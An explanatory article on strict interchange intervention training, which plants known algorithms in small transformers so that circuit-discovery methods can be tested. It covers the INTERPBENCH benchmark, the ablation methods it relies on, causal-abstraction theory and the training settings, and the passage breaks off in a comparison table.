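# Strict interchange intervention training: planting a known circuit in a transformer and checking that the rest does nothing

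## Why train a known circuit into a transformer?

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) trains a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen parts of the network while the remaining parts have no influence on the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) introduced SIIT in *INTERPBENCH*, along with a benchmark of the same name containing 86 transformers with planted algorithms. They wanted test cases for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. Researchers have many methods for finding the part of a network that does a given job, but they know the right answer for very few networks.

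### The transformer as a graph

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The heads move information between token positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

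*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream and treats it as a shared channel. Each attention head or MLP reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

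Because components only add to the stream, the output of a head in layer 2 reaches an MLP in layer 9 directly, and no layer in between has to pass it on. It is therefore reasonable to draw the network as a graph in which each head and each MLP is a node. An edge from one component to a later one stands for what the earlier component's output contributes to the later one's input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) counts 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, using a finer graph that splits each head into its query, key and value (roughly, what the head looks for, what it matches against and what it copies).

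A circuit is the set of components and edges that carries out a given task, and circuit discovery is the search for it. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it removes one incoming edge at a time and measures how much further the network's predictions move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold, it leaves the edge out permanently. The components and edges that remain form the proposed circuit.

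Faster methods estimate the importance of every edge from gradients and keep the top few. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC with one such method, EAP-IG, at matched circuit sizes. In models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, and the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. One reason for the gap is that EAP-IG ranks edges separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working path. But even high recovered accuracy is only indirect evidence, because a subgraph can perform the task without being the one the full model relies on.

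### Replacing a component's output

To find out whether a component matters, a researcher runs the network with that component's output replaced and looks at what happens to the answer. Three replacements are common:

- An **interchange intervention**, also called resample ablation, runs the network on a base input while the component keeps the output it produces on another input, the source.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over a dataset.
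- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros.

Suppose a network answers "yes" when the total written to its output is above zero, and "no" otherwise. The last component before the output writes 2, 4, 4 and 6 on the four inputs of a dataset. The fourth input is the base, and everything else in the network adds up to −3 on it.

| Run on the base input | Component writes | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 3 | yes |
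| Interchange, with the first input as source | 2 | −1 | no |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | no |

So what we conclude about the component depends on the replacement. It also depends on the source input, since only the first of the four possible sources changes the output. The component's node effect is the share of interchange interventions that change the output, which is 0.25 for this base input.

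Now put in the same place a component that writes 4 whatever the input. An interchange intervention swaps 4 for 4 and changes nothing, and neither does mean ablation. Zero ablation takes the total from 1 to −3 and flips the answer. The component carries no information about the input, and yet the network needs the constant it supplies. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, raise this objection to zero ablation, which also gave them noisy results in practice, and they use averages instead. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchange interventions, citing the argument that both zeros and averages can put the network in a state that no real input produces. (In the example the average happens to be a value that the component does take. Had it only ever written 2 or 6, it would not be.)

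### A circuit found by hand

Given a threshold, ACDC returns a subgraph for any network and any task. Grading that subgraph requires a network whose circuit is already known. A common stand-in is GPT-2 small, with the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand for the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

The task is to complete a sentence that names two people, such as Mary and John, and then ends with a clause like "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The published circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped by role into seven classes, three of which are the main ones. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to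 make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the other four classes, two smaller ones help detect the repetition, one lowers the right answer's score, and one consists of backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are disabled.

That last class surprised the researchers. They knocked out all the name mover heads at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. A test that removes heads one at a time can miss this kind of redundancy.

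Wang and colleagues' other checks gave mixed results for the circuit. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the score gap, but a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about equally well. A harder test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares how the two behave. They behaved alike when the sets were randomly chosen or were whole classes of heads. But a greedy search found sets for which the results differed by as much as 87% of the original score gap, and the smaller circuit did about as badly under that search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the most demanding tests. The 87% that the circuit kept is also specific to mean ablation. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, re-tested it with a stricter procedure based on resampling, and attributed the discrepancy with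 the published figure partly to resampling being more destructive here than averaging.

Gupta and colleagues checked more directly whether the circuit's boundary is in the right place. They measured the node effect of the components of GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI sentences. The mean effect was 0.028 inside the published circuit and 0.009 outside it, but the two groups overlap. A quarter of the components inside the circuit had an effect of 0.008 or less, and 0.008 was the median for those outside.

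It is less clear how much can be concluded from the mean effect of 0.009 outside the circuit. The formula in *INTERPBENCH* counts an intervention as having an effect when the resulting output differs from the correct answer, so a sentence that GPT-2 small gets wrong without any intervention would count against every component. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 0.7% of sentences, which would account for 0.007 of the 0.009. This floor depends on how answers are scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of only about 80% on the task, presumably because it counts any other top-ranked word as an error. That scoring would put the floor at about 0.2, which is inconsistent with effects this small. Comparing only the two names fits the numbers, so I think *INTERPBENCH* probably scored answers that way.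 If it did, most components outside the circuit have almost no effect.

 The outliers remain, though, and they are what a grader of discovery methods has to worry about.

The largest outlier is the first MLP, which Gupta and colleagues left out of these averages. Its node effect is 0.999, the highest in the table, so replacing its output changes the answer almost every time. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads and left the MLPs to future work, though they noticed that the first was the only MLP whose removal on its own did serious damage. Gupta and colleagues say that the reference circuit used to grade ACDC does not label the first MLP as part of the circuit either. This is hard to reconcile with the description by Conmy and colleagues, who built that reference and say it includes all connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads.

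The reference circuit is less reliable for edges than for components. The hand analysis linked classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one class to every member of the next, which gave 1,041 edges. They warn that such reference circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. When they ran ACDC with a low threshold, it kept several heads that the hand analysis had not reported. The algorithm may have kept these heads by mistake, or the reference may have omitted them, but they count as errors in the score either way.

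The reference circuit can itself be wrong. For example, other researchers had studied a four-layer model by hand and found a circuit for completing Python documentation strings. ACDC picked out a head missing from their original eight-head version, and they later added that head to improve performance. Two heads they had included turned out to be irrelevant on the test sentences.

Now that language models do interpretability work, testing on a well-known circuit has another problem, because an agent that can recite the circuit may score well without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including name movers, S-inhibition heads and the layer and number of particular induction heads. The answer cites the published work as its source, though it credits the wrong organisation.

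### A circuit written as a program

One can avoid all this by building the network from a known algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. It takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The paper's running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "x a c x" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks which tokens are "x", and Tracr compiles this step into an MLP. It then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one, and this step becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. The circuit is certain because the compiler placed every piece, but the weights look nothing like those of a trained network. Most of them are zero, and so are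 most of the activations.

When a model's circuit is known for certain, a bad score shows that the method for finding it failed. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a Tracr model that reverses lists and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it (0.5 is chance). ACDC scored 0.200 with interchange interventions and a perfect 1.000 with zero ablation. On the IOI circuit, switching from interchange interventions to zero ablation lowered the score from 0.869 to 0.539. The first setup certainly failed on the list-reversing model, but the drop on IOI might reflect the method, the reference circuit or both.

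The perfect score still deserves some suspicion. The idle parts of a compiled network already output zero, so zero ablation probably works better there than it would in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

They also tried to make the models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The compiled model had stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single quantity. Although the training had rewarded agreement with the original at every layer, the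 compressed network departed from the program, so the compiler's annotations no longer described it exactly. The compression also didn't change the network's layout, so components that were entirely zero stayed in it.

SIIT aims to produce a transformer whose weights are set by gradient descent, as in an ordinary network, but whose circuit is chosen beforehand. Gupta and colleagues take a known circuit as the specification, usually that of a Tracr program and in one case a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They then train a separate transformer, with more heads than the circuit needs, using losses that train the chosen components to match the specification and penalise any influence from the others.

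## What does ordinary interchange intervention training leave unchecked?

SIIT extends interchange intervention training (IIT). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced IIT as a way to build what people already know about a task into a network that still learns from data. IIT trains the network to react to interchange interventions as the chosen algorithm would. But it intervenes only on aligned components, which have a role in the algorithm, and not on off-circuit components, which are supposed to do nothing.

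### The loss

IIT uses two models. The high-level model is the algorithm to be planted, written as a small causal graph with a rule for computing each variable from the variables that feed into it. The low-level model is the network. The researcher chooses an alignment, Π, which maps each high-level variable V to the part of the network, Π(V), that should compute it. In SIIT, that part is one or more attention heads or MLPs. Geiger and colleagues also worked with other architectures, and aligned variables with quarters of an image layer or slices of a hidden vector.

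Each training example is a pair of inputs, a base b and a source s. Both models undergo the same interchange intervention, or swap: V in the high-level model and Π(V) in the network take their source values. The high-level model's answer then serves as the label for the network's answer:

> IIT loss = Σ Loss( H(b, V ← s), N(b, Π(V) ← s) ), summed over all pairs (b, s)

H and N are the outputs of the high-level model and the network after the swap, and Loss is an ordinary training loss such as cross-entropy. The formula constrains only these outputs and sets no target for the numbers inside Π(V). It also covers only one variable. For several variables, Geiger and colleagues add one such loss for each, so every intervention still replaces a single variable.

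Their worked example is a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. The output is correct for all four combinations of inputs. The high-level model has one variable for each input, V₁ for x₁ and V₂ for x₂, and the alignment maps V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

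With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping V₁ gives the high-level model a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it answers "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, which gives a total of −0.05, so the network answers "false". There are 32 such tests (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables), and the network fails six. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two models give the same answer, is 81.25%.

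A single gradient step on this failure fixes all six. It raises the weights from x₁ to h₁ and from x₂ to h₂ by about 0.05 each, changes the constant from −1 to −0.9488, and slightly increases the output weights on h₁ and h₂. The same swap now gives about 0.13, so the answer is "true", and IIA is 100%. The loss is still above zero, because an answer only has to fall on the right side of the threshold to count as correct. In a deeper network, the gradient splits at the swap and runs back through both the base run and the source run, so the weights below the swap receive two updates.

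Geiger and colleagues wanted better generalisation as well as a known structure, and generalisation did improve considerably. In one task the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test set used digits in positions where they had not appeared during training. Standard training reached 99.10% accuracy on the training data and 0% on the test data, while IIT reached 93.93% on the test data, with an IIA of 94.85%. IIT needed to swap values between different positions in the grid to achieve this, and test accuracy was 0.09% without those swaps. Results were weaker on a navigation task, where IIT alone scored 0.26% on directions that were absent from training.

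A comparison with data augmentation is more informative for planting circuits. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues made extra training sentences by exchanging phrases between examples. Networks trained with these sentences had excellent accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which means they gave the right answers without the intended structure. IIT produced both the right answers and the intended structure.

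IIT can train a network to follow a high-level model whether or not that model is accurate. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained a network to follow a simulator of diabetes patients, and it predicted blood glucose better than the same network with standard training. They warn that if the causal model is wrong, IIT will impose the wrong model on the network. This is a hazard in medicine, but not when building a test case, where the builder can choose any algorithm.

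### The claim about zero loss

If the loss is zero, every term in the sum is zero, so the network and the high-level model agree after every swap. Geiger and colleagues prove this, assuming that the training loss is never negative and is zero only when the outputs match. They also make the stronger claim that this agreement is a constructive abstraction, as defined in Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

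Beckers and Halpern ask when a coarse, high-level causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed, low-level one. They begin with a map, τ, from complete states of the low-level model to states of the high-level model. An intervention that fixes some low-level variables leaves a set of low-level states possible. If τ maps that set onto exactly the set of states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, the two interventions correspond under τ.

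The high-level model is an abstraction if intervening at the low level and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the corresponding high-level intervention. Three versions of this matter here:

- An ordinary **abstraction** comes with a list of allowed interventions, and the condition has to hold only for those.
- A **strong abstraction** has no such list. The condition must hold for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one.
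- A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. There may also be a leftover group that has no high-level variable.

Off-circuit components belong in the leftover group. Fixing a leftover variable rules out no high-level state, so it corresponds to the high-level intervention that does nothing. In a constructive abstraction, fixing a leftover variable must therefore have no effect on anything in the high-level model, including the output.

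Beckers and Halpern show how this can fail with an example from physics. The low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass still allows any pair of energies, since velocity and height can vary, so the matching high-level intervention is to change nothing. But an object with velocity 1 and height 1 has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 if its mass is set to 1, and energies of 1 and 19.62 if its mass is set to 2. Changing nothing in the high-level model can't produce both results, so it isn't a strong abstraction of the low-level model. It becomes an ordinary abstraction if we exclude interventions on mass alone.

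### Gupta's counterexample

In an online account of *INTERPBENCH*, its first author, Rohan Gupta, objects that IIT similarly omits a whole class of interventions. Constructive abstraction covers interventions on off-circuit components, but the IIT loss includes none. He accepts that the proof by Geiger and colleagues works for the interventions they consider, but says "it isn't what we want".

He had the AI model Claude write out a formal counterexample. It uses a high-level model with one variable between input and output, and a network with two hidden units, one aligned and one left over. The IIT loss is exactly zero, yet fixing the leftover unit at a certain value flips the network's output while the high-level output stays the same.

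For example, suppose the input is 0 or 1 and the high-level model copies it to the output. In the network, the aligned unit copies the input, the leftover unit is 0 on every input, and the output is their sum. Every swap of the aligned unit gives the right answer. But if the input is 0 and someone sets the leftover unit to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1.

The objection is correct as a point about definitions, since zero IIT loss doesn't imply constructive abstraction. The gap goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper that IIT builds on. That paper contains a longer proof for BERT, a 12-layer language model. The proof lets the leftover parts of the network take any value when it matches low-level interventions with high-level ones. Its last step has to show that matching interventions have matching results, but it relies only on successful swaps at the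 aligned location.

In BERT, this omission matters even for ordinary values. The network reads its answer from a single vector in the final layer, which belongs to the leftover group. Replacing that vector with its value on another input makes the network give the other input's answer, whatever the aligned location holds. The same problem arises in any network that passes the aligned value through a leftover layer before the output.

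A more general version of the theory avoids the dispute by specifying which interventions count. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a relation between two models using a map between interventions, and the models need to agree only where that map applies. The result for IIT can then be limited to aligned interventions, in which case it implies nothing about interventions on the rest of the network.

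### What zero loss does guarantee

How much the counterexample matters in practice depends on whether the leftover unit ever takes the value that causes the problem on a real input. In the numerical illustration it never does, because the unit is always 0. A short argument shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen.

Write a(x) for the value of the aligned component on input x. Write c(x) for the values of everything else that reaches the output in parallel with it, including any direct path from the input. The network's answer is then some function f(a(x), c(x)). Suppose that the high-level variable fully determines the correct answer, H(x), and that the loss is zero on every ordered pair of inputs. Swapping the aligned component then always gives the source's answer:

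> f(a(s), c(b)) = H(s), for all b and s

If we instead leave the aligned component alone and swap everything else, the base keeps a(b) and receives c(s), so the network outputs f(a(b), c(s)). This is the left-hand side of the equation above with b and s exchanged, so it equals H(b), the correct answer for the base. The parallel off-circuit components, swapped together, therefore cannot change the answer through any values they actually take.

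The argument also holds when training is imperfect. Each failed swap of the aligned component on one ordered pair is also a failed swap of everything else on the reversed pair. Over all ordered pairs, the two error rates are equal, so an IIA of 99% means swapping the whole off-circuit side gives the correct answer 99% of the time.

In practice, researchers sample the base-source pairs. For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues drew 50,000 base inputs with 20 sources each, or one million base-source pairs. Their training set of 500,000 sentence pairs allows 250 billion. A perfect score on a sample does not rule out rare failures.

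Gupta's counterexample meets the conditions of the argument, with a single determining variable and a single leftover unit. The value that causes the problem therefore never occurs on a real input. An interchange intervention on the leftover unit can only insert values that do occur, so it would also miss the problem. In the numerical illustration, the intervention replaces 0 with 0, which changes nothing, much like swapping 4 for 4 in the earlier example of a constant component. The penalty that SIIT adds relies on interchange interventions, so it would not detect this violation, although Gupta describes the penalty as "exactly the condition missing above".

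A violation may not count against the circuit if it requires a value that never arises, because a circuit is supposed to explain how the network does its task on the inputs it receives. The violation could still matter on unfamiliar inputs or in a test that uses zero ablation. But the practical case for intervening on off-circuit components rests on networks where ordinary values cause violations.

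### Off-circuit components that cancel or relay

Gupta and colleagues give such a case in *INTERPBENCH*, where the high-level model computes 3x + 2 and only one of the network's three nodes belongs to the circuit. In an illustration with specific functions filled in, the aligned node computes 3x + 2, one off-circuit node computes x, the other computes −x, and the network outputs the sum of all three. The base input is 1 and the source input is 4.

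| Run on the base input | Aligned node | Off-circuit nodes | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 1 and −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the aligned node | 14 | 1 and −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap one off-circuit node | 5 | 4 and −1 | 8 | 5 |
| Swap both off-circuit nodes | 5 | 4 and −4 | 5 | 5 |

The network has perfect accuracy and zero IIT loss. Swapping the off-circuit nodes together doesn't change the output, as the guarantee implies. But swapping only one of them changes the output from 5 to 8, because its contribution no longer cancels the other's.

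This would spoil the network as a test case, because a discovery method that resamples one edge at a time would find that each off-circuit node affects the output, and the benchmark would count that correct finding as an error. Training could plausibly leave something like this behind. Gupta recalls that off-circuit nodes, which started from random weights, kept adding noise to the dimensions meant for the signal. The IIT loss penalises such noise when it changes the answer after an aligned swap, but it does not penalise contributions that cancel. Gupta and colleagues found off-circuit components with large effects in networks trained with IIT alone.

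An off-circuit node can also compute part of what the aligned node is supposed to compute. In a variant of the illustration, the aligned node computes only x, and a later off-circuit node reads that value, doubles it and adds 2. The output is the sum of the two nodes, which is still 3x + 2. Swapping the aligned node from 1 to 4 changes the later node's value to 10, so the model gives the correct output, 14. But if the aligned node stays at 1 and only the later node is swapped, to 10, the output is 11 instead of 5.

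The guarantee doesn't cover this network, because the off-circuit node depends on the aligned node instead of running in parallel with it. The IIT loss is still zero, although most of the calculation happens outside the planted circuit. A transformer doesn't need a later node to relay the aligned node's output, since the residual stream carries each component's output directly to the end. So it is reasonable to require that later off-circuit components have no effect, even though the final layer of BERT could not meet this requirement.

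### Two variables, swapped one at a time

The guarantee also assumes that one variable determines the answer. With two variables, a single off-circuit component can control the output without raising the IIT loss. For example, let the input x be 0 or 1. The high-level model copies x into two variables and outputs their logical AND. The network has an aligned node for each variable and an off-circuit node that also holds a copy of x. The network outputs the AND of the aligned nodes unless both disagree with the off-circuit copy, in which case it outputs the copy. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 0.

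| Run on the base input | Aligned nodes | Off-circuit copy | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the first aligned node | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the second aligned node | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap both aligned nodes | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap the off-circuit copy | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one aligned node is swapped, the other still agrees with the copy, so the exception never applies. The network passes all eight single-variable tests (four ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables), and its IIT loss is zero. Yet whenever the two aligned nodes agree with each other, as they do on every ordinary input, the output equals the off-circuit copy.

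Swapping both aligned nodes at once reveals the fault. If the loss included that joint swap, the guarantee would apply again, with the pair of nodes as the single aligned component. For larger circuits, one could test every combination of aligned variables, but n variables have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, or 1,023 for ten variables. Gupta mentions this exponential growth as one reason the approach is hard to scale. The training procedure in *INTERPBENCH* also draws one high-level variable at a time, so its IIT loss misses the same kind of fault. But swapping the off-circuit copy alone also changes the answer, from 1 to 0, and SIIT adds a penalty for such changes.

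## How does SIIT train the network?

SIIT keeps the IIT loss and adds swaps of off-circuit components, training the network to give the correct answer in spite of them. Gupta and colleagues call the added term the strictness loss:

> Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b, C ← s) ), summed over all pairs (b, s)

Here y(b) is the correct answer for the base input b, and N(b, C ← s) is the network's output on b with an off-circuit component C set to the value it takes on the source input s. The loss is cross-entropy when the answer is a category and mean squared error when it is a number.

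The target is the correct answer, not the network's own answer without the swap. If training only penalized changes in the answer after a swap, a network that gave the same output for every input would satisfy the penalty. With the correct answer as the target, the network also has to solve the task while one off-circuit component carries information about the wrong input.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss makes off-circuit components constant on the task's inputs, though not necessarily on others. The formula requires slightly less, since a component's output may vary with the input as long as the variation doesn't affect the answer. A component may also supply a constant that the rest of the network needs, as the component that always writes 4 does in the earlier example.

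### Three updates per batch

The algorithm repeats four steps until the network passes its tests or the training budget runs out:

1. Draw a base input, a source input and a high-level variable V at random. Run the high-level model on the base with V's value from the source. Its answer is the label.
2. Make the same swap in the network, at the components aligned with V. Compare the output with the label, multiply the loss by the IIT weight, and update the network.
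3. Draw an off-circuit component at random and swap in its value from the source. Compare the output with the correct answer for the base, multiply by the strictness weight, and update again.
4. Run the network on the base with no swap. Compare the output with the correct answer, multiply by the behaviour weight, and update a third time.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised training. Gupta and colleagues adopted it from IIT to keep the network from fitting only the runs with swaps.

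For example, the earlier Tracr program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its circuit consists of the marking MLP in the first layer and the averaging head in the second. The benchmark's network for this task has two layers with four heads and one MLP each, so eight of its ten components are off-circuit. Suppose the base is "x a c x", the source is "a x x x", and the algorithm draws the marks as the high-level variable.

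| Update | Swapped component | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | The first MLP | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Strictness | An unused head in the second layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Behaviour | None | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Swapping the first MLP gives the averaging head the source's marks (0, 1, 1, 1), so the target becomes the source's fractions. Swapping an unused head should change nothing, so the target stays the same as in the run without a swap.

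Suppose the unused head leaks, and the network outputs 0.8 instead of 1 at the first position. The squared error there is 0.04, which averages to 0.01 over the four positions. Gupta and colleagues set the strictness weight to 10 for this task, so the weighted loss is 0.1. Training can reduce that loss by making the head write less or by making later components insensitive to its output.

In practice, each update uses a batch of 512 such pairs. The second and third updates each start from the weights produced by the update before.

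The settings files that Iván Arcuschin released with the models, in *Add new models*, switch on an option called "detach_while_caching". If it does what its name suggests, training treats the source's values as fixed numbers, so gradients run back only through the base run, not through both runs as in the IIT of Geiger and colleagues. A swap would then leave the swapped component's weights unchanged, and the strictness update would mainly train the rest of the network to ignore that component. Gupta reports that the strictness loss drastically shrank the outputs of some off-circuit components. That could still happen with the option on, because every component also runs on the base input in other updates, and those do change its weights.

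Gupta also considered two more direct ways to keep the rest of the network out of the computation: stopping gradients from flowing outside the circuit, and freezing the weights there. He says that neither worked as well as the strictness loss, though he gives no figures. His tentative explanation is the noise from off-circuit components described earlier. Neither alternative trains those components to reduce their noise. The noise is also hard to avoid in such small networks. The smallest ones in the benchmark have ten components writing to a residual stream of only four numbers.

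### The models and the recipe

The first release by Gupta and colleagues had 17 models, of which 16 implement Tracr programs and one performs the IOI task. They later added 69 more, all based on Tracr programs, for a total of 86. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the 85 programs from a few examples. The other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer published in 2024.

The compiled Tracr transformer serves as the high-level model and also supplies the correct answers. The trained network has the same number of layers but up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two. The extra heads are meant to be off-circuit. Each compiled head is aligned with a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP with the MLP in the same layer. Gupta and colleagues also halved the internal dimension of the heads. The residual stream is as wide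 as all the heads in one layer combined, and the MLP is four times as wide as the stream.

The resulting networks are very small. In Arcuschin's files, the model that adds 1 to each number has 384 weights, not counting embeddings and biases. One of the largest, which scales a sequence by its maximum, has 1.44 million.

The tasks are also simpler than some of their names suggest. One model is supposed to calculate the ratio of vowels to consonants in each word, but its vocabulary has only ten tokens and its input contains no letters, so it only has to learn the right answer for each token. Many of the later tasks also treat each token separately, for example by taking its absolute value or rounding it.

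For such tasks the planted circuits can be identical. At least ten of the later models share the same list of circuit edges. Seven of these are among the ten models in that upload, and three are in an earlier upload with the same title. The networks compute different functions, but a discovery method has to find the same edges in each. The benchmark therefore contains fewer distinct circuits than models.

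The IOI model is the only exception to the Tracr recipe. It has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 numbers. It implements a simplified, hand-written version of the circuit, with each step aligned to an entire layer. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token, where the model should predict the name, and count ten times as much as the ordinary loss on the other tokens.

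Gupta and colleagues trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, with a validation set a fifth as large. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by running averages of its recent gradients. *INTERPBENCH* gives a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for all the main models, but the released files list 0.01 for at least eight of the 16, so reproducing a particular model requires checking its own settings.

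Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, which is a long time for networks of this size.

### When training stops

The 16 main models were trained until their validation scores for IIA and SIIA both reached 100%. IIA covers swaps of aligned components. SIIA, its strict counterpart, is the share of swaps of off-circuit components that leave the network's output unchanged. When accuracy without swaps is also perfect, an unchanged output is the same as a correct one.

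For tasks with numerical answers, Gupta and colleagues count an output as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.05. That is strict enough for the example above, since different fractions with denominators up to four are always further apart than that. The same tolerance is listed in the settings for a later model that computes these fractions on sequences of up to 60 tokens. Near the end of a 60-token sequence, one more "x" changes the correct answer by only about 0.017, so an output that is off by two tokens could still pass.

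At least in the smallest tasks, most validation inputs have probably also appeared in training. The original fraction model has a vocabulary of six tokens and takes sequences of four or five, so there are at most 9,072 possible inputs (6⁴ + 6⁵). Even the smallest training set has 20,000 inputs, so it must contain many repeats. This overlap isn't much of a problem for a test model, which only needs to follow its circuit on the inputs it will receive. But interchange interventions use pairs of inputs, and 9,072 inputs would allow about 82 million pairs, so a validation score of 100% still covers only a sample of them.

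*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out another limit of the original check, which computed IIA for only one aligned component in each validation batch. The paper instead tests every aligned component and averages the results.

### Choosing the strictness weight

The three losses compete, because the behaviour loss rewards the network for using any component that helps, while the strictness loss discourages it from relying on most of them. The IIT and behaviour weights were 1 for all 16 main models. The strictness weight varied by task: it was 0.4 for nine models, 0.5 for one, 1 for five, and 10 for the model that computes fractions of "x". The only other main model with numerical answers used 0.4, so small squared errors alone may not explain the weight of 10.

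Gupta and colleagues tested different strictness weights on four randomly chosen tasks, training for at most ten epochs (passes through the training data). A weight of 0.5, half the value of the other two weights, gave the best average results. SIIA fell at lower weights and IIA fell at higher ones. The test scores dropped by up to 20% when the weight was below 0.5 but by no more than 10% when it was above, so it seems safer to set the weight too high than too low. However, more than half of the main models used 0.4.

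These runs lasted ten epochs, whereas the released settings allow up to 2,000 for most of the main models. A weight that gives the best scores after ten epochs may only be the one that makes the network learn fastest at the start.

A second experiment used seven tasks, 20 epochs and ten random seeds for each setting. The results varied a lot between tasks. Some scores barely changed between seeds, while others had a standard deviation of 4–5 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues also give average standard deviations of 8.07 points for SIIA, 9.37 for IIA and 7.04 for accuracy. These are larger than the spread reported for the most variable tasks, so the averages presumably include variation between weights as well as seeds. Some tasks did not reach 100% within 20 epochs. A researcher planting a new circuit should therefore expect to try several settings.

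### The revised recipe

Anders and Garriga-Alonso changed the training procedure while trying to build models in which several circuits share an MLP. Gupta and colleagues adopted most of the changes for the 69 later models.

The first change is to the three updates. Gupta and colleagues had found that adding up the losses and making a single update gave worse results, and Anders reproduced this. He found it troubling because three separate updates pull the network towards the minima of three different functions, so it may settle at a point that is not a minimum of their sum.

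He suspected Adam's memory. Two settings, beta 1 and beta 2, control how slowly the optimiser forgets past gradients and past squared gradients. The default for beta 2 is 0.999, which corresponds to a memory of roughly 1,000 updates. When Anders lowered it to 0.9, or roughly ten updates, training on the summed loss converged:

> L = L(IIT) + L(strictness) + L(behaviour), with each term multiplied by its weight

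This fits his explanation, but he reports no experiment that isolates the optimiser's memory as the cause. Gupta and colleagues say that the single loss also made training more stable.

The second change is to the strictness loss. The original algorithm swaps one off-circuit component at a time. The new one selects each off-circuit component with probability one half and swaps all the selected ones together, so that components have less chance to compensate for one another. In the fraction network, which has eight off-circuit components, this would swap four on average.

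| | Main 16 models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per batch | Three | One, on the summed loss |
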